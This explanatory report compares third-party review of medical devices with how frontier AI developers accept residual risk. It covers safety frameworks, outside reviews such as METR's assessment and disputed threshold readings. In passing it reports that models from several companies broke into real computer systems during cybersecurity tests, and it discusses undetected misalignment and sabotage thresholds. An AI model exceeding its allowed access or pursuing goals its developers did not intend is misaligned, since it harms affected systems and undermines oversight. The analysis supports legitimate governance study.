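Nobody issued a final certificate, so the investigation can't show that the hip would have reached patients. A spokesman for SGS, another certification company named in the investigation, said that its technical review would have caught the problem, while ITC said it had complied with the law (Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*). The reporters also didn't pick notified bodies at random, and finding one willing reviewer is little evidence about the average one. But a manufacturer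 that is free to keep asking needs only one approval, so it could still get a device approved even if 48 of 50 notified bodies would refuse it.

British MPs described this practice, known as forum shopping, a week after the investigation appeared. They found that manufacturers sought approval in the countries with the least strict regimes, according to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012). When one notified body rejected a device, some manufacturers took it to another, which passed it. The MPs suggested that notified bodies consider publishing every approach they received, including incomplete ones, according to IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution.

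### What the EU changed

The EU adopted its current Medical Device Regulation in 2017, partly in response to PIP, and it has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules address the gaps that PIP exploited. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the riskiest class, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. Schmitt said a similar check would have exposed PIP.

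The regulation also makes it harder for a manufacturer to shop around for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays it.

Few results are available yet. Many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, and nobody seems to have compared recalls before and after the new rules while controlling for other causes.

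### Recalls in Europe and the United States

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved under the older EU system between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) had led to a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

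After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices. With only 11 cases in the smaller group, the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.4 and 6.2. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

Every device in the study had EU approval, so those approved first in the United States had passed two reviews. Of the 232 devices in the other group, 103 had no US approval. The study therefore comes closer to comparing one review with two than to comparing a private reviewer with a public one.

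The two reviewers also applied different standards. For the riskiest devices, the FDA wanted evidence of effectiveness, often from large clinical trials, while a notified body could approve a device that was safe and performed as the manufacturer intended. FDA review might have done better because it demanded more evidence, regardless of who paid for the review. Manufacturers may also have launched less mature versions in Europe, and Hwang and colleagues concluded that products introduced earlier in their development were more likely to cause harm.

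Recalls are also an imperfect measure of how well a review worked. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 28,556 US devices and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared through the lighter 510(k) route. The devices with full approval were riskier to begin with, and people may watch them more closely after sale, so stricter review presumably didn't make them more dangerous. Hwang and colleagues' adjustments account for some of these differences between devices, but they can't capture them all.

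A newer comparison points the same way, less firmly. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, studied 230 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Manufacturers later recalled 58 of the 184 that they had launched abroad first (31.5%) and 9 of the 46 that they had launched first in the United States (19.6%). (The article's discussion says that earlier studies found greater risks for US-first devices, but Hwang and colleagues, whom it cites, found the opposite.)

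The researchers give no significance test for the recall gap. By a simple test, a gap this large would occur more than 10% of the time even if the two groups had the same underlying rate. US-first launches also became more common over the period, so those devices had less time to be recalled, and fewer of them were implants. Since the FDA had approved all 230 devices, a lack of FDA review can't explain the difference.

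Outsiders have had little evidence to work with. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes how Heneghan and colleagues tried to investigate British safety alerts from 2006 to 2010. They asked the manufacturers of 192 devices which body had approved each device and on what clinical evidence, but only four manufacturers supplied the data.

### Auditors in Gujarat

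The Indian experiment comes much closer to isolating the reviewer's incentives. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

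In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees on average, set in advance |
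| Rechecks | Little oversight | A second team repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the most accurate auditors, in year two |

To check how truthful the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the second team to a sample of those factories. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the second team found that 59% were above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the second team's readings.

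The first team's readings clustered just below the limit, as would be expected from graders with an incentive to pass the factories. The second team's readings did not cluster there, which rules out the possibility that the factories had cleaned up just enough to pass.

Across all pollutants, about 29 in 100 readings under the old system were false passes. The reform cut this by 23, or roughly 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained only by better auditors replacing worse ones. The same auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, which weakens an older argument, attributed by Duflo and colleagues to Bazerman and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

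Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than in the other group, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the other group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. If the regulator had ignored the audits, honest reports would probably have had much less effect.

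Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but they didn't randomise the timing. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging whether a medical device is safe enough.

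### What stricter review costs

A reviewer can also be wrong by holding back something useful. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, in Hwang and colleagues' sample, devices that needed a new full approval from the FDA reached US patients a median of 36.3 months after European patients. The gap was only one month for devices that needed 510(k) clearance. Recall databases don't include patients who would have benefited from a device during the three-year delay.

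In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to weigh the two kinds of error for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from and American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But companies had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents, whose trials were nearly five times as large.

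The researchers estimated that Europe would still have gained from more testing. In their model, net benefits were highest when trials ran at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which was about as strict as US policy. European doctors also seemed to learn from the American trials. They used a stent more, and more consistently, while it was going through a US trial, but the researchers saw no such pattern for other stents. Europe's quicker approvals therefore looked better than they would have if the FDA had been equally quick.

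The study covers one product, stents, and the value of evidence on their effectiveness. Grennan and Town treat the safety standard as the same in both places, so their results don't show how strict safety review should be or who should carry it out. They found that good monitoring after sale could make shorter trials worthwhile, since doctors would learn how a stent performs while patients already had access to it.

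The EU's 2017 medical device rules may have caused some deaths while preventing others. Gandjour modelled their effect in Germany in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (2026). In his central case, manufacturers withdraw 15% of devices because of the rules, and about 535 more people die each year because no adequate substitute exists. Delays in certification cause about 1,330 additional deaths on a one-time basis. But he also estimates that safer devices prevent between 225 and 1,875 deaths a year. His simulation gives a 28% chance that the yearly harm from withdrawals exceeds the benefit.

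That figure depends heavily on guesses. Gandjour assumes that the rules prevent 75% of deaths caused by devices, but nobody knows how many such deaths there are, and his range for Germany is 300 to 2,500 a year. If the true number is near 300, even perfect review couldn't make up for 535 deaths from withdrawals. His model is better as a warning that tighter review can do net harm than as evidence of whether the EU's rules have done so.

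### What makes a reviewer independent

Who chooses the reviewer probably matters more than who pays. The FDA also charges manufacturers for reviews, but the law sets the fees, and a company that dislikes the FDA's answer can't take the same device to a rival agency. Duflo and colleagues point out that in Gujarat, central payment alone would have left factories free to look for a lenient auditor. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that fits this explanation. It compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

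The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000 still has a reason to invent the readings. If the fee is raised but nobody rechecks the results, the auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe.

Rechecking needs something that a second person can measure. In Gujarat, the second team usually arrived within a couple of weeks and sampled the same outlet with the same method. A second reviewer of an insulin pump could repeat the tests of its sensor, but couldn't measure whether the company had given enough weight to a small risk of death. On that question, independent reviewers may disagree in good faith, and paying them to agree with a second reviewer could teach them to guess what that reviewer will say.

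An honest reviewer can still miss problems if the maker controls what it sees. TÜV Rheinland could have missed the industrial silicone even without a financial tie to PIP, if it saw only what PIP chose to show it. The Gujarat reform left a smaller version of this problem, because factories still knew the date of each audit and could run their pollution controls harder that day.

Liability gives the reviewer a reason to use its access, and gives victims someone to sue when the maker is bankrupt. But Shavell's point about firms that can't pay applies to reviewers too. If all 400,000 women with PIP implants had won the €40,000 that Schmitt claimed, damages would have totalled €16 billion, far more than most testing companies could pay. A reviewer facing claims that large might also refuse to certify useful devices, since it would be liable for a dangerous approval but not for a harmful delay.

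## Who accepts residual risk at frontier AI companies?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body appears to decide. Advisers, directors and outside experts can influence the decision, but no outsider can block a release the way a notified body can keep an insulin pump off the EU market by refusing to certify it. The companies also word their acceptance criteria so loosely that an outsider could rarely show that a model didn't meet them.

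### The frameworks in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, so some of OpenAI's rules may have changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation".

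Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have broadly similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements.

Anthropic has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, and the higher if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, though for now it applies only to AI research.

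OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the April update added an earlier tier that requires Google to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant.

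### From test to release

Suppose a new model might be able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, not only the scores, and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.

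OpenAI may then release the model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each one to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users, or giving access only to people they trust. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. Their report must assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice.

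Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, rather than for each release, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. For the weapons example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include programs that screen for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Each risk report must describe the risk that remains after the safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

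| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the assessment | In-house experts | OpenAI staff |
| Who advises | Other employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | OpenAI's leadership |
| Role of directors and trustees | They hear afterwards, but must approve the report if comparison with rivals is a major part of the case | A board committee oversees the decisions |
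| Role of outside experts | They must review certain reports and can publish their criticism | They test models or safeguards if OpenAI thinks it worthwhile and they are available |
| What employees can see | At least 200 get the full report | They can request a summary |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of any risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The trust is separate from the board and exists to keep the company to its public mission. A reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. These rules address part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors.

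The timing of the outside review is weaker, because the verdict may arrive after the decision. Anthropic's executives approve a report, then send it to the board. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier. Each year it also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its procedures, but that check excludes "substantive outcomes". As with TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP, the reviewer could find the paperwork in order while the product was dangerous.

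Giving many employees access to the full report may do more to discourage an overly generous grade. If 200 people have read it, someone is more likely to notice if the public version is misleading. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

At Google DeepMind, a designated internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Infusion pump makers also write safety cases, but they send them to the FDA. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

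### Could a model fail?

OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" without setting a level of risk. A safeguard can fail the test that staff have chosen for it, but the framework doesn't specify how much risk may remain once every safeguard has passed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The company with the patient database had to enter a 2 instead of a 3 to get under its limit. OpenAI has no such limit, so it could report its honest estimate of the risk and then decide that the risk was sufficiently minimized.

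OpenAI's firmest rule applies at the Critical threshold, where its framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An outsider could check whether development had stopped, but OpenAI writes the standard for resuming it. Reaching the threshold did not rule out a release for OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical, for cyberattacks, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

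Anthropic requires its reports to explain whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". A model fails if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the benefits are too small, but no amount of risk is automatically too much. As with the insulin pump, a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any single risk. But a pump's benefits and risks fall mostly on the same patient, and researchers can count both, whereas Anthropic weighs benefits to the world against a risk of global catastrophe. When the company relies on comparisons with rivals, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so staying in business at the frontier can help justify the risk.

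Earlier versions of the policy were easier to fail. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version listed the safeguards required at each capability level. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite kept a table of thresholds and demanding safeguards, but turned the most ambitious column into recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to meet those for the lower weapons threshold and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

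Neither Anthropic's policy nor the main text of OpenAI's framework states a numerical risk tolerance, which matches what Campos and colleagues found across the industry in February 2025. OpenAI defines how severe a harm must be but not how likely it may be. Anthropic describes its risk reports as quantifying risk, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its headline claims in words rather than numbers. According to the report, it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developers didn't intend) that nobody has noticed, and catastrophic harm from such a model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

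A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60% would put the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 0.4%. A reader who takes them to mean 5% and 50% would put it at 2.5%, about six times as high. Both could agree with the claims as written and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses regardless of what other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people already face from other models and tools. A model can have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if a rival has already released something just as dangerous.

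In a hypothetical example, two companies have equally capable models. If both use weak safeguards, the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1.05% a year. If only one does, the chance is still 1%, because attackers use that company's model. If both use strong safeguards, it falls to 0.1%. Each company can truthfully argue that its own weak safeguards add only 0.05 percentage points when the other's are also weak, but together they make the risk about ten times as high as it would be if both used strong safeguards.

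Anthropic cited this kind of problem as its reason for the February rewrite. It had previously promised to reduce its absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It still requires itself to analyse absolute risk in its reports, and to admit when that risk is significant even if the marginal risk is small.

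In the example, a company that improves alone bears the full cost and removes less than 5% of the danger, so marginal risk does matter to the decision. But a developer must grade its rivals' safeguards as well as its own to estimate marginal risk, and it has much less information about theirs. It also has a reason to grade rivals' safeguards harshly, because its own model seems to add less risk when theirs look worse.

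OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its capability threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the release of other dangerous models can't make a new one look less capable. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. This baseline for accepting risk can rise as more models appear, so the Frontier Model Forum's warning about risk creep applies to it.

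### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

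The public announcement is useful because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival is less reassuring, because if the rival's safeguards stop 10% of attacks, OpenAI could meet it with safeguards that stop 20%. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, since attackers could already use the rival's model.

Under OpenAI's clause, a weaker system can become acceptable because a rival's safeguards are worse. Competition tends to raise the standard for medical devices, since an older pump can become unacceptable once a rival offers a better sensor.

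Anthropic's clauses add commitments instead of removing them, but Anthropic had already withdrawn the kind of unconditional promise that OpenAI's clause makes an exception to. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay development.

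These clauses leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait. Under its policy, it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with its executives.

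Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution. Lotz reports that it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Because these steps held back Anthropic's own work, they are better evidence of its intentions than the wording of its policy. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

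When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This is the policy's strongest check on executives, and it covers the argument most open to abuse. But it applies only if someone recognises that the comparison with rivals played a "major role". An executive who believes the benefits would justify the risk anyway could sign the same report without the board's approval.

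### Who may change a threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice, but it keeps a public log of what changed and why.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed the wording of two thresholds. Anthropic (2026) explains that the February wording of the threshold for automated AI research could mean a doubling either of researchers' productivity or of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In April it chose the second meaning, which is probably harder to reach, since Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double progress.

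In July Anthropic added that steady progress wouldn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If AI tools doubled the pace of research just as other sources of progress declined, capabilities might keep improving at the old rate, and the model wouldn't cross the threshold despite the tools' enormous effect. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration, which a constant pace doesn't show. That's a sensible purpose, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have set the same threshold if it had nothing to lose by crossing it.

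Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. Unless the Trust asks for an external review, Anthropic must get one only when a report covers such a model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's own assessment therefore helps determine whether external review is required, much as an organisation's own risk assessment does for prior consultation under data protection law.

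On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published the day before had said Anthropic's newest released model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's pace and the second a single model. But the policy automatically requires a review when a model crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November finding triggers that requirement. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation under the policy. Even so, outsiders have reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports.

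At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and set the thresholds. The main text of OpenAI's framework sets no notice period for changes, but it says that OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed early evidence that the model Astra might have reached it. Constantin reported the rewrite of the framework the same day, two weeks before OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

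Revising rules at that point removes much of the value of writing criteria in advance, though it may be innocent, since it's hard to specify safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown. A fixed notice period, or a rule that new criteria apply only to later models, would make it easier to tell whether a revision was necessary or just convenient. Anthropic's policy includes neither. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a separate framework on the speed of AI research.

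### The developers' reasons for keeping the decision

Developers know their models better than anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, examines its inner workings and tests its safeguards. An outsider who sees only the finished product would miss much of this. But Amodei also wants companies to host embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators can learn what the staff know, the developer's knowledge becomes a weaker reason to let it make the final decision on residual risk.

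Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Knowing how well a safeguard performs doesn't tell us whether any available safeguard is good enough for a far more capable model.

Speed is another reason. OpenAI says it can now release better models more often, so it needs tests that keep pace. It asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". An outside approval that took months could hold back useful models, including those that help people find and fix security flaws. Still, Anthropic's six-week delay was longer than the 30 days it gives external reviewers. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a close race, but much of the disadvantage comes from waiting when competitors don't. If every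 leading developer had to wait 30 days, none would fall behind another because of it.

Developers also argue that the science is too immature for fixed rules. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It also says that detailed lists of controls proved too rigid. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An approval body that enforced today's tests might block safe models and pass dangerous ones that scored well.

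That is a good argument against a rigid checklist, but it does little to justify letting the developer judge its own case, because who makes a decision matters more when it depends more on judgement. Anthropic's policy comes close to acknowledging this. It says that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. It also says that there are not yet well-established organisations to review its reports, so handing over the decision immediately would mean relying on reviewers with little experience.

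Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company at the frontier can pull others towards better practice. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often then became more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field.

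Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks the tradeoff is bad, because Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI faster, and the company's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei's anecdotes show that companies copy practices that help them hire, but not whether those practices reduce risk by more than the added competition increases it. The two agree that liability for harm isn't enough to make developers careful and that the law should also regulate them.

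## How have AI companies' risk judgements fared when outsiders checked them?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the fullest outside checks of an AI company's risk judgements. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. METR also judged that an earlier Anthropic report gave too little support for its conclusion. Some of the plainest errors came to light outside these reviews, when models from at least three companies broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

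### A figure just below two

Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. A single model could become able to substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of progress could double from its baseline. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and progress looks likely to speed up further.

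In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the factor as roughly two would have told readers more.

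Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below 2 matched its best estimate, 1.97. But readers who saw only that statement could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold. Like any grade just under a limit, the 1.97 is weak evidence of motive on its own. The private report was fairly candid, but the public one omitted its most useful doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had described a borderline judgement.

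### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study of the pace of Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR received more than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and its staff's accounts of them.

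Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
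| The index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the low figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

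Even a firm estimate that the pace of progress had doubled would not have shown whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average over a 19-month period that may have been unusually slow. The policy's baselines include the fastest extended progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest earlier pace, which is less than a doubling.

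The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called this a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted material. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, and Cotra explains how a speedup that large could only double overall progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall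 progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the researchers' speedup would have to be the square of the algorithms' speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner.

Her result is close to the staff's figure, but the match is weak confirmation. Each step relies on a simple assumption, and METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

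### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says in the redaction statement that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, and warned that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

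Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied for the company on X, in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. His role makes him one of the two executives who accept the company's residual risk. He said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

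The second reason deserves some weight, because publishing a method for faster research could worsen the race that worries Anthropic's critics. But it is a reason to withhold the details from rivals, not from every outsider. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

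Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, but Sato said on METR's behalf that none of this affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, likewise reports in its redaction statement no important omissions beyond those noted in the text. The speed of research is more sensitive, because the best evidence for the finding is also what a competitor would most want.

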